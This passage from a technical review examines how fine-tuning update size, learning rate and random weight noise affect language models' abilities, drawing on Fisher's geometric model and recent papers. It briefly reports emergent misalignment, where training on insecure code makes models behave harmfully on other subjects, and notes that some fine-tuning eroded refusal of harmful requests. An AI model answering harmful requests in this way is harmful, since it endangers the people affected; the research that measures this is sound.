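|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Closer |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Past the optimum, but closer |
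| 2 | −1 | Equally far away |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | Farther away |

The step length is ηa times the distance z to the optimum, so an ηa above 2 means a step longer than 2z. In that case, each step lands farther from the optimum than the last.

The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate, and a rate that is too high for that direction can still be much too low for others. If the highest curvature is 100, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02. Even at 0.02, the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction with a curvature of 0.01 shrinks by only 0.02% per step, so halving it takes about 3,500 steps.

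This rule applies to plain gradient descent. Adam moves each weight by roughly one learning rate regardless of the slope, so a weight considered alone ends up farther from its best value only if it started less than half a learning rate away. Fisher's model has the same limit in one dimension. But billions of weights moving together can still overshoot along a steep direction that combines them.

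Overshooting concerns the training loss. An update can damage other behavior without any overshoot in that loss, so a smoothly falling training loss is not evidence that the side effects are small.

A long step can also lead to a different optimum. In Ridenhour's example, a valley separates two fitness peaks. With moderate steps, a population starting near one peak overshoots it slightly and then settles there. With steps about four times as long in one direction, the population jumps across the valley and settles on the other peak.

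Fisher assumed a single optimum, but neural networks have many equally good ones. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, can change the weights substantially but leaves every output unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to make that swap, but the example shows that a large update does not always change behavior. Liang and colleagues also suggest that updates with similar gains on a task may differ in robustness or safety.

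### Shared weights

Most mutations have detectable effects on only a few of the traits that biologists measure. In an ordinary language model, by contrast, nearly every weight helps calculate nearly every output, so it is more useful to ask how much a change made for one output alters the others than how many it alters.

A model with two weights can show the problem. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that fine-tuning has to raise the output for the input (1, 1) by 1. The output has the same slope with respect to each weight, so gradient descent raises both weights by 0.5. This also raises the output for the input (1, 0) by 0.5, even though that input was not in the fine-tuning data.

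Multiplying every input by 10 and dividing the original weights by 10 leaves all the model's outputs unchanged. The fine-tuning input becomes (10, 10), so raising its output by 1 takes an increase of only 0.05 in each weight, and the update norm falls from 0.71 to 0.071. But the off-target input is now (10, 0), so its output still rises by 0.5. Dividing the update norm by the norm of the original weights would give the same value before and after the rescaling, but only because every weight shrank by the same factor.

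A smaller update can be more disruptive than a larger one. With the original inputs, the shortest update that teaches the target raises each weight by 0.5 and has a norm of 0.71. Raising only w₂, by 1, has a norm of 1 and teaches the target equally well, but unlike the shorter update, it doesn't change the output for (1, 0). A penalty on distance from the original weights would favor the shorter update. Gradient descent would reach the longer one only if the training data included the off-target input, paired with the model's original output.

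In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a more general result about such side effects, which they call spillover. Their theorem uses the directions in weight space that affect the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Each output's direction is its gradient, the vector of its slopes with respect to every weight. All the combinations of these gradients form the fine-tuning tangent space, which in the two-weight model is the line through the origin and (1, 1).

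Tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how strongly movement within this space affects off-target outputs. Its square, γ², is the smallest average squared change in those outputs that a one-unit move of the weights can produce, across all directions in the space. In the two-weight model, a one-unit move raises each weight by about 0.71, which changes the off-target output by the same amount, so γ² is 0.5.

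The theorem is a lower bound:

spillover ≥ C(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²

Spillover here is half the average squared change in the off-target outputs. ‖r₀‖ is the size of the correction that the new examples require, σ is the greatest sensitivity of the fine-tuning outputs to the weights, and C is a positive constant. In the two-weight model, γ is 0.71, ‖r₀‖ is 1 and σ is 1.41, so the expression in brackets is 0.5, which equals the off-target change.

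The proof has three main steps. To correct the outputs by ‖r₀‖, the weights must move at least some minimum distance that depends on σ. If they don't move far, nearly all of the movement stays inside the fine-tuning tangent space. Moving in any direction in that space changes the off-target outputs by at least γ per unit of distance. Small movement is therefore one of the conditions that guarantee spillover. Multiplying all the inputs by 10 makes both γ and σ ten times larger, so the bound stays the same while the update shrinks.

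The theorem's minimum spillover still depends on size, but on the size of the correction. For a given model and set of fine-tuning inputs, doubling the required correction quadruples the minimum spillover. The bound covers any change in outputs, good or bad, so it doesn't show that the off-target behavior gets worse. Because the bound is only a minimum, an overlap of zero wouldn't guarantee that nothing else changes.

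Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of small model: a linear model, a two-layer network, and a network with a single attention layer, the component that lets language models relate different parts of a text. They trained each model on two groups of artificial inputs, fine-tuned it on a few examples from the first group with changed answers, and measured the spillover, or how much its outputs changed for the second group. With 32 fine-tuning examples, as the number of underlying directions the two groups shared increased from none to all six, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model.

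Increasing the spread of the second group's inputs moved them farther from the fine-tuning examples and increased spillover. This shows that distance between inputs doesn't protect a model, but the result is less surprising given that larger inputs magnify the effect of any weight change in a linear model.

The experiment most relevant to update size added a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. In the attention model, the penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the two groups of inputs had a lot in common.

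It is much less certain that the theorem describes real language models. The theorem assumes squared loss, while language models are normally trained on the negative logarithm of a probability. It also assumes plain gradient descent that ends up fitting the new examples exactly. Awasthi and colleagues expect that the argument could extend to other training methods, and they used Adam in their experiments.

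The condition on the amount of data is the hardest to meet. The theorem requires far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights, and the bound weakens as examples are added, because γ depends on the least disruptive direction in a growing space. If each of Drake and Eberstadt's 6,000 pieces of insecure code had only 100 tokens and the model scored 100,000 possible tokens at each position, there would be 60 billion outputs, more than the model's 32 billion weights, and the theorem wouldn't apply. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful data such as insecure code leads to harmful behavior on many other subjects. Awasthi and colleagues offer overlap as a plausible explanation, but they say confirming it will take more detailed experiments on real language models.

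## What happens when a model's weights are changed at random?

Small random changes to a large model's weights do much less harm than a simple reading of Fisher's formula suggests. On some tests, more than half of these changes leave the score as good as before or better. As the changes get larger, they destroy the model's abilities, often suddenly. These experiments are the closest test of Fisher's prediction because the changes are random, like the mutations he described.

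### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, so a typical weight moved by about that much. They mapped the effects of 1,000 such changes on three math tests, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For two of the tests, they also report what share of 500 randomly changed models scored at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that beat the original by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size. Gan and Isola call such a dense patch of improved models a thicket.

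Fisher's formula seems to predict the opposite trend. With the same noise on each weight, the length of the change grows with the square root of the number of weights, from about 22 in the smallest model to 179 in the largest. If every weight counted as a trait and the distance to the optimum stayed the same, x in Fisher's formula would be 64 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, and almost no change would help. At least one of those two assumptions must be wrong. The number of directions that matter may grow much more slowly than the number of weights. The pretrained weights may also be some distance from the optimum for any particular task, since pretraining minimizes the average loss over many kinds of text.

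Gan and Isola illustrate the effect of distance from the optimum with a small network that learns to continue simple curves. When the network was pretrained on several kinds of curve, some of 1,000 random changes to its weights made it better at continuing a straight line. When it was pretrained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect at them, and random changes did not improve it. Fisher's model predicts this lack of improvement at the optimum.

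The shares above 50% are harder to explain. A very small change is as likely as its opposite, which has the opposite effect, so about half of such changes should help. Curvature in Fisher's model can only lower that figure. A share of 64% could mean that accuracy is lower at the original weights than in most directions around them, which is how Gan and Isola describe the larger models. But they counted ties as successes and sampled the models' answers at random. If the original model scored slightly low by chance, all 500 comparisons would look better than they should.

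We can't properly compare these data with Fisher's curve, because Gan and Isola measured the shares at only one noise level. A share of 8% corresponds to an x of about 1.4, so the formula predicts that only 0.25% of changes would help at twice the noise, but they didn't publish a measurement at that level. The 8% is also a poor starting point, since the smallest model solved only 0.1% of Countdown problems in their main comparison.

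### Flat basins with steep edges

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters progressively farther in a random direction, testing general knowledge, math, coding and refusal of harmful requests along the way. Scores barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. They call the flat region a basin, and its width depends on the ability and the model. In the Llama and Qwen models, coding collapsed at a shorter distance than general knowledge. In the Mistral model, refusal had a much narrower basin than general knowledge.

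Qwen2.5-7B's average score for refusals was still at least 0.9 out of 1 after random noise of 0.003 per weight, a change with a total length of about 251. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, moved its weights by 38 at one learning rate and 101 at a higher one. A random change can therefore be several times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning update and still do little damage to refusals.

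Larger models had wider basins. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's, and the half-billion model's was small. This may explain much of the trend in *Neural Thickets*, because noise of 0.001 could be near or beyond the edge of the smallest model's basin but well inside the largest model's. If so, smaller changes should help small models too. Liang and colleagues tried noise levels of 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003 on three tests. At small enough levels, the best of 30 random changes improved the score at every model size from half a billion to 7 billion parameters. Part of that gain is luck, because they used the same questions to pick the best change and to measure its improvement.

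A basin with a steep edge implies that random changes do little damage until they reach a threshold size, after which they do far more. In Fisher's model, by contrast, the average damage from a random step grows with the square of its length from the start. Differences in how the tests measure damage may help reconcile the two patterns. Chen and colleagues graded complete answers written by the models. They note that an earlier study, which instead scored the probabilities that models gave to answers, found a gradual decline.

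A simple calculation shows how a gradual decline can look like a cliff. Suppose that the chance of a serious mistake at any one token grows with the square of the noise, and that a single mistake ruins a 200-token answer:

| Noise, relative to the lowest level | Chance of a mistake per token | Answers with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.64% | 28% |
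| 16 | 2.56% | 0.6% |

This is only an illustration, because real models can recover from some mistakes. Chen and colleagues have no definitive explanation for the basins, but they suggest that large networks have many equivalent weight settings, which may lie close enough together to form a continuous region. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes a small early decline hard to see.

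The basin result applies only to random directions. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability had collapsed by the shortest distance they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between random directions and the most damaging one, depending on the data. Brief training on harmful examples moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of only 27, about a tenth of the basin's width, yet the model lost its abilities and answered with stock phrases such as "Sure, here is". Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst, but they estimate that it applies only to updates with a norm of at most 0.1.

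### Are the improved models really specialists?

Gan and Isola report that the random changes that helped one task most tended to hurt others. They ranked 500 changes on each of seven tasks in math, coding, writing and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This value is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, and it rose with model size.

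Unrelated rankings are consistent with each task having its own steep directions, but they don't show that improving one task worsens another. If the rankings are unrelated, a change that ranks near the top for math will typically be average for chemistry, and an average change is harmful only if most changes make chemistry worse. Chance errors in the scores also make rankings look less related than they are.

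To use the thickets, Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 changed models that scored best on 200 examples, and had them vote on each answer. The method raised the Countdown score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 10.8% to 63.6%, and in many cases matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement was only in formatting. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.7% on GSM8K, with 19.0 points of that coming from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

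In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues obtained most of the same benefit without changing any weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. They added a random number to each token's score, using the same numbers for every question. They created thousands of variants this way, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. Across 28 combinations of model and task, this method was statistically indistinguishable from random weight changes in 22, better in three and worse in three.

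Voting alone explains a lot of the gain in strong models. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, scored 66.6% on Countdown by itself and 91.8% with 50 selected weight changes. The unmodified model scored 92.0% when it answered each question 50 times, with some randomness, and the most common answer was used as its final answer. Weaker models benefited more from selection because most of their random answers were bad.

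The selected changes were also barely better than randomly chosen ones. The best single change improved OLMo's Countdown score by 11 points on the problems used for selection, but only 2.4 points on new problems. On a sample of 200 new problems, the original model scored 67.7%, models with randomly chosen changes averaged 69.4%, and models with changes from the top 50 averaged 69.7%.

Dufour and colleagues therefore undermine the idea that selection finds hidden experts, but their results agree with the simpler observation that random changes of this size do little harm. When they randomly changed one matrix at a time in OLMo's first block of layers, 92% to 98% of the changes to several matrices beat the original model on the selection problems. It seems unlikely that so many changes each uncovered a new skill. The original model's score may have been somewhat low, so that almost any change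 raised it. Dufour and colleagues' language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, so the high shares at 32 billion remain untested. They also say that useful structure may still exist near the original weights.

They did measure how the effect of noise changes with its size. For each random change, they used the slopes of OLMo's outputs to predict the result if the effects of the individual weight changes simply added up. Where the noise changed the model's top choice of token, the prediction gave the same new token 97.5% of the time with noise of 0.00025, 89.7% at 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. At the noise level in *Neural Thickets*, then, random changes mostly act as small pushes on the output that are about as likely to help as to hurt. The curvature effects that make large steps harmful in Fisher's model become important only at higher noise levels.

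### How wide is the region where a behavior appears?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offered another explanation in November in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They propose that a random change succeeds when it lands in the region where a behavior appears, so wide regions should be easier to hit.

To measure these regions, they trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector to the model's internal activations at each layer, whatever the input. They did this in 18 models for nine behaviors, including answering in French, talking like a pirate and copying the input. Then they stretched, shrank and rotated the vectors. At least half of the trained effect typically survived when they rotated the vectors by up to 50 degrees, or when they kept the length between 0.61 and 1.86 times the original, so a shift could fail by being either too small or too large.

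For the random search, they drew 300 changed models at each noise level. They usually used six noise levels for GSM8K and three for each behavior. They scored every model on 32 examples and retested the best 20 on 64 new ones. A model counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points.

On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested models were experts. The share was 87% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 12% for a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and 3% or less for ten of the 18 models. The share did not rise steadily with model size, although a gain of 10 points is harder for a model that already scores well.

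Experts were much rarer for the nine behaviors, at 1.3% of retested models. The search found at least one expert in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behavior. The quarter of combinations with the narrowest regions had none, while 17% of the quarter with the widest regions had at least one. No random change produced an expert at French, pirate speech or playing a grumpy critic. Random changes seem more likely to shift a test score slightly than to produce a distinctive new behavior.

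The link with width is plausible but rests on those 12 successes, and the correlation across all the combinations is modest (0.27). Gröger and colleagues also measured width in the model's activations, whereas the noise was in its weights. On GSM8K, successful random changes typically moved the activations in a direction about 77 degrees from that of a trained shift adapter, well outside the 50-degree limit for the nine behaviors. They didn't report the same limit for GSM8K, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but a random change may not need to land in the region around the trained shift to succeed. Their results also don't test Fisher's curve, because they report the share of experts only at the noise level that worked best.

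### Why noisy training improves and then declines

A single random change inside the basin may be nearly harmless, but some training methods make hundreds of noisy changes in a row. Evolution strategies, for example, move a model toward the random changes that produced the most reward. They are convenient for studying the combined effect of many noisy changes because the researcher controls the noise directly.

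These methods can fine-tune models with billions of weights using only about 30 random changes per step. Liang and colleagues found that the number needed did not increase between models with half a billion and 7 billion weights, which fits their view that a few steep directions control most of the improvement. Every random change moves the model some distance along these directions, and the rest of the change makes little difference to the reward. If improvement required moving in one particular direction among billions, 30 random changes would hardly ever make useful progress, and larger models would need many more.

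The lack of an increase is better evidence for that view than the leveling-off after 30 to 40 tries, which would happen with almost any bell-shaped distribution of results. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 averages 2.0, and the best of 100 averages only 2.5.

Liang and colleagues' mathematical model, in which drift in flat directions eventually outweighs the early gains, also shows how large the loss becomes when the settings stay fixed. Each step pulls the weights toward the optimum and also gives them a random jolt. Let α be the learning rate, σ the noise level and N the number of random changes per step. The jolts in any one direction accumulate until the pull balances them, and by then they have reduced the average reward by about

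ασ²/4N

This holds for any direction with some curvature, provided the learning rate is small. The weights drift farther in a flat direction, but the same amount of drift raises the loss less, and the two effects cancel out. The main difference is time, since a direction with one-twentieth of the curvature takes about 20 times as long to reach its full effect on the loss. In their example with 16 steep directions and 112 flat ones, the flat directions account for about seven-eighths of the eventual loss, and most of that appears after the steep directions have stopped improving.

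For performance to decline, the model must also start far from the optimum in the steep directions, where it can gain quickly, and close to it in the flat ones, where noise can only make things worse. This is a reasonable description of a pretrained model learning a new task. As the formula predicts, varying the number of random changes per step affected both when performance on GSM8K peaked and how far it then fell. Liang and colleagues suggest stopping near the peak or reducing the noise during training. They also accept that performance in real training could decline for other reasons, such as the weights drifting into a region with different curvature.

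The formula covers only the reward that training optimizes. If changing the weights in some direction has no effect on that reward but a large effect on another behavior, training doesn't correct random drift in that direction, and the damage to the other behavior keeps growing with the number of steps. That could help explain why an evolution strategy damaged a model's other abilities more than GRPO did. Halving the learning rate halves the amount of the optimized reward eventually lost to noise, but the model then takes about twice as many steps to learn.

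## Do higher learning rates and longer training cause more forgetting?

Higher learning rates usually cause more forgetting, even when models learn the fine-tuning data equally well. The effect of longer training is less consistent. Some models do most of their forgetting early and then level off, while others get worse at unrelated tasks before getting better at them. A learning rate can also be too low. In several experiments, models learned much less at a low rate, and in one, short training at a lower rate carried over less well to unrelated tasks.

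Forgetting is still common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the models they came from and reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points in general abilities such as instruction-following. That comparison doesn't isolate the learning rate. *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022) does vary the rate. Translation models trained on medical English–French text at a higher rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ got much better at medical text and much worse at other language pairs. The experiment didn't match what the models learned, so either the higher rate or the extra learning could explain the loss.

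### A few large steps or many small ones

Adam moves each weight by about one learning rate per step, so a thousand steps at 10⁻⁵ and ten thousand steps at 10⁻⁶ can move a weight equally far if every step goes in the same direction. Random movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it would typically move the weight about three times as far in the high-rate run as in the low-rate run. If damage grows with the square of the distance, random movement does ten times as much damage in the high-rate run. Training at a low rate for many steps should then cause less forgetting for the same progress. Lowering the rate without adding steps mostly results in a smaller update and less learning.

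Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, came close to testing this. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human ratings. After a short warm-up, each run kept its learning rate constant until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, or for 30,000 steps. To measure general ability, they averaged accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Every model lost some general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more.

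This comparison is matched only on training loss, which Rofin and colleagues chose deliberately. They don't say how to balance forgetting against performance on new conversations.

They also argue that the size of the update can't trivially explain the gap, because models with equal training loss have moved equally far in terms of the training objective. But models with equal loss can have different update norms. In the two-weight model described earlier, updates with norms of 0.71 and 1 taught the target equally well. Higher learning rates may have produced larger updates here, as they did when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on Alpaca. The experiment therefore makes extra learning an unlikely cause of the extra forgetting, but larger updates remain a possible cause.

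### Why small steps preserve more of the original model

Rofin and colleagues attribute the result to feature drift, a change in how the model represents text internally. To measure it, they found the main directions in which a layer's activations vary before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the angles between the two sets. The average is zero if fine-tuning doesn't change those directions. At equal training loss, the average angle was larger for models trained at higher learning rates, and most of the difference appeared early in training.

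They then measured the loss and the angle at points between the old and new weights for individual steps within the first 100 steps of training. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell more slowly as the distance increased. A longer step therefore caused more drift for each unit of improvement.

A single weight can show how this leads to more drift at the same loss. Suppose the weight is at 1, its best value is 0, and the loss is half its square. Moving it by 0.4 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.18. Moving it by 1.6 overshoots to −0.6 and also gives a loss of 0.18, with four times the drift. Small steps help because training recalculates the gradient after each one and can correct course before going too far. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't favor small steps, because four steps of 0.1 in a straight line end up in the same place as one step of 0.4.

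The same pattern appeared in a simple artificial network with 100 possible features. Pretraining had given the network some features that the new task needed and some that it didn't. The new task had fewer training examples than there were features, so many sets of weights could fit the data. Both small and large steps reached a training loss near zero, but large steps erased much more of the pretrained features that the new task didn't use.

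### When is a low rate enough?

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from learning rates that were too high. They trained three models on about 10,000 medical calculations based on patient notes and, from each run, kept the checkpoint that did best on those calculations. Their general score is an average of results on tests of skills such as instruction-following, grade-school math and programming.

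| Model | Medical score at 10⁻⁶ | Medical score at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General score at 10⁻⁶ | General score at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

The Gemma runs are nearly matched in how much medicine the model learned. It learned slightly more at the lower rate, yet its general score was also 41 points higher. The two Qwen models learned more medicine at the higher rate, by three and five points, but lost 24 and 29 points of general ability.

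Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, it has the form

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit allows some forgetting however small the steps are. Being an upper limit, it also doesn't prove that larger steps must cause more forgetting.

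They also find that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability before training. An example with four times as many hard tokens therefore needs steps half as long. This fits an experiment on classifying shopping results, in which a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave a better trade-off than 5 × 10⁻⁶ when the training answers included written reasoning, but the two rates did about equally well when the answers contained only a label.

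Lin and colleagues report that low learning rates didn't always prevent forgetting and sometimes left a noticeable gap in performance on the target task. That gap can be much larger when the training data contains a lot of information the model could not have predicted.

### Learning rates that follow the loss

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose three tasks with many hard tokens: facts about 200 fictional authors, university chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. Their method, FINCH, lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the model improves.

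The reasoning starts from plain gradient descent, where a step's length is the learning rate η times the length of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, and Prashant and colleagues show that its length is at most a constant times the square root of the loss L. If the network's outputs change smoothly with its weights, a step of limited length can do only limited damage to old abilities. This gives

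forgetting per step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

with constants C₁ and C₂. Setting η to κ/√L, where κ is a constant, keeps the first term the same throughout training. If the loss falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25, the learning rate doubles each time. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

In the results below, the first number is the score on the target task, and the number in brackets is the average change on four general tests, in percentage points. For Galician, the target score is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's, adjusted for ties.

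| Task and model | Standard fine-tuning | Low rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 (−9.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| New facts, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 (−9.0) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 (−10.9) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 (−9.6) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 (−14.3) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
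| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 (−8.5) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

FINCH and standard fine-tuning are closely matched on the target tasks, but FINCH's total loss on the general tests is 93% smaller. Learning these tasks therefore did not require the extra forgetting seen in standard fine-tuning. Training at the low rate preserved general abilities almost as well as FINCH but led to much less learning. On the new facts, Qwen started at 53.5% and gained only about 12 points at the low rate, compared with 30 under standard fine-tuning.

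That comparison is somewhat biased against low learning rates. Prashant and colleagues picked the highest rate that kept average forgetting under two points, and no run made more than five passes through the data. A low rate might have done as well with many more steps.

Their derivation also doesn't fully explain why FINCH works. They trained with a version of Adam, which largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so a batch with a high loss doesn't necessarily produce a longer step. Capping the gradient's length at a hundredth of its normal limit barely changed the Qwen model's accuracy on the new facts (81.8%) or its average loss (8.3 points), as expected if Adam rescales the gradient anyway. FINCH may help mainly by keeping steps small early in training, when Rofin and colleagues saw most of the difference in drift arise. Comparing FINCH with a schedule that starts equally low and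 rises regardless of the loss would test this.

Another option is to reduce the influence of hard tokens. At the higher learning rate, Lin and colleagues' method for doing this raised their average general score from 38.1% to 50.2%, while the medical score fell from 55.8% to 54.2%. But on the fictional authors, where the hard tokens are the names and facts to learn, Qwen reached only 62.5% with the same method.

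Penalizing distance from the original weights gave mixed results. On the new facts, the penalty cut Qwen's average loss from 9.6 points to 5.4 with no change in accuracy. On Galician, it made no real difference to Llama, but it increased Qwen's loss from 14.3 points to 18.6 while Qwen learned slightly more. Prashant and colleagues tried only one strength of penalty, so a stronger one might have done better. Still, these runs don't support the idea that staying closer to the original weights reliably prevents forgetting.

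Some of the measured forgetting is also a change in style. After standard fine-tuning on the new facts, the average length of Qwen's answers on the instruction-following test fell from 1,721 characters to 572. Shorter answers could fail instructions about length or format even if the model had lost no knowledge.

### Longer training can reverse early losses

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 math problems with long written reasoning. Their main model was Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been through pretraining but not instruction training. After one pass through the data, it was much better at math but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, or 640 steps, it was better than the original at both:

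| Test | Original | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH500) | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Instruction-following | 64.2% | 68.9% |

The low point tended to coincide with very long answers, in which the model kept exploring unproductive lines of reasoning. With more training, its answers became shorter and more accurate, so testing only an early checkpoint would have overstated the final side effects. The runs aren't matched, since the longer one also learned more math. But the longer run did not do worse on the other tests, as it should have if extra learning always caused extra damage.

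In these short runs, Ren and colleagues found that the benefits of math training carried over to other tests even less at a lower learning rate than at their default of 5 × 10⁻⁵. This may be because the low-rate run stopped nearer the bottom of the dip, in which case a longer run at the same rate might have recovered.

Training runs with the same number of steps can have different outcomes. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 steps with the same batch size. One made eight passes through 2,500 examples, and the other made a single pass through 20,000. The run with repeated examples scored higher on both graduate-level science (59.9% versus 46.8%) and instruction-following (63.4% versus 59.8%).

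The quality of the data mattered even more. Training on the same math questions with the default settings, but with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4% and even lowered the math score slightly. Model size mattered too, as a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the long reasoning gained little or got worse on every test. The improvements did not extend to safety. Training on the long reasoning made all three models tested more likely to answer harmful requests.

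### Does the damage build up gradually?

General ability doesn't always decline in the same way as training becomes more aggressive. When Rofin and colleagues used Tülu 3, a different set of instruction data, general ability fell quickly at first and then stayed nearly level while the training loss kept falling, so longer training caused little additional forgetting.

Ren and colleagues saw damage appear late in training. Doubling training to 16 passes did no general harm as long as the learning rate declined over the run. With a constant rate, scores on some unrelated tests fell near the end. Doubling that constant rate lowered scores broadly, including in math.

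*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) gives an example of a wide safe range of learning rates. Full fine-tuning of Falcon3-7B on 50 million tokens of math and biology text gave the same results at 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The model improved by 16.9% on math text, its performance on general text didn't change, and it got 0.6% worse on code. Training got worse or became unstable at rates above this range, and the model learned too little from the same amount of data at rates below it.

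That study's own method, which trains layers without passing gradients between them, had a clearer threshold. Performance on general text hardly changed at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but got 6.5% worse at 3 × 10⁻³, where the model also learned less math. Past such a threshold, the model does worse on both the old tasks and the new one, so there is no trade-off between them. These thresholds resemble the flat basins found with random weight changes, but a learning rate is not a distance, so it can't directly show how wide a basin is.

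### Catastrophic overtraining

A model's earlier training also affects how much it forgets. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction training on Anthropic-HH it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science test. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a single badly chosen rate can't explain the result. They did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

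To find the cause, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. They first added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity on general web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The same noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. Up to a point, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed this effect, but beyond it the noisy models got worse. With larger noise, this point came earlier.

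Springer and colleagues also worked out an example showing how better models can be more fragile. A two-layer linear network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the network stores each feature as a product of weights in the two layers, so the weights in one layer multiply any noise in the other. With d features and noise of size γ per weight, this adds 2dγ²σ to the average loss, or 0.5σ if d is 100 and γ is 0.05. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1, and the noise adds back 0.5, so the feature is still worth learning. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04, and the noise adds 0.1, so the network would do better without it.

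The second test replaced the noise with fine-tuning on six datasets, including math, code and question answering. At a fixed learning rate, general perplexity rose more in models with longer pretraining, and higher rates made the rise larger. The same learning rate can produce updates of different sizes, so only the noise test directly shows that a change of the same size does more damage after longer pretraining. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each model and dataset, longer pretraining eventually worsened general perplexity for four of the six fine-tuning datasets and target-task performance for two. A lower rate could delay the damage, but the model learned less of the new task.

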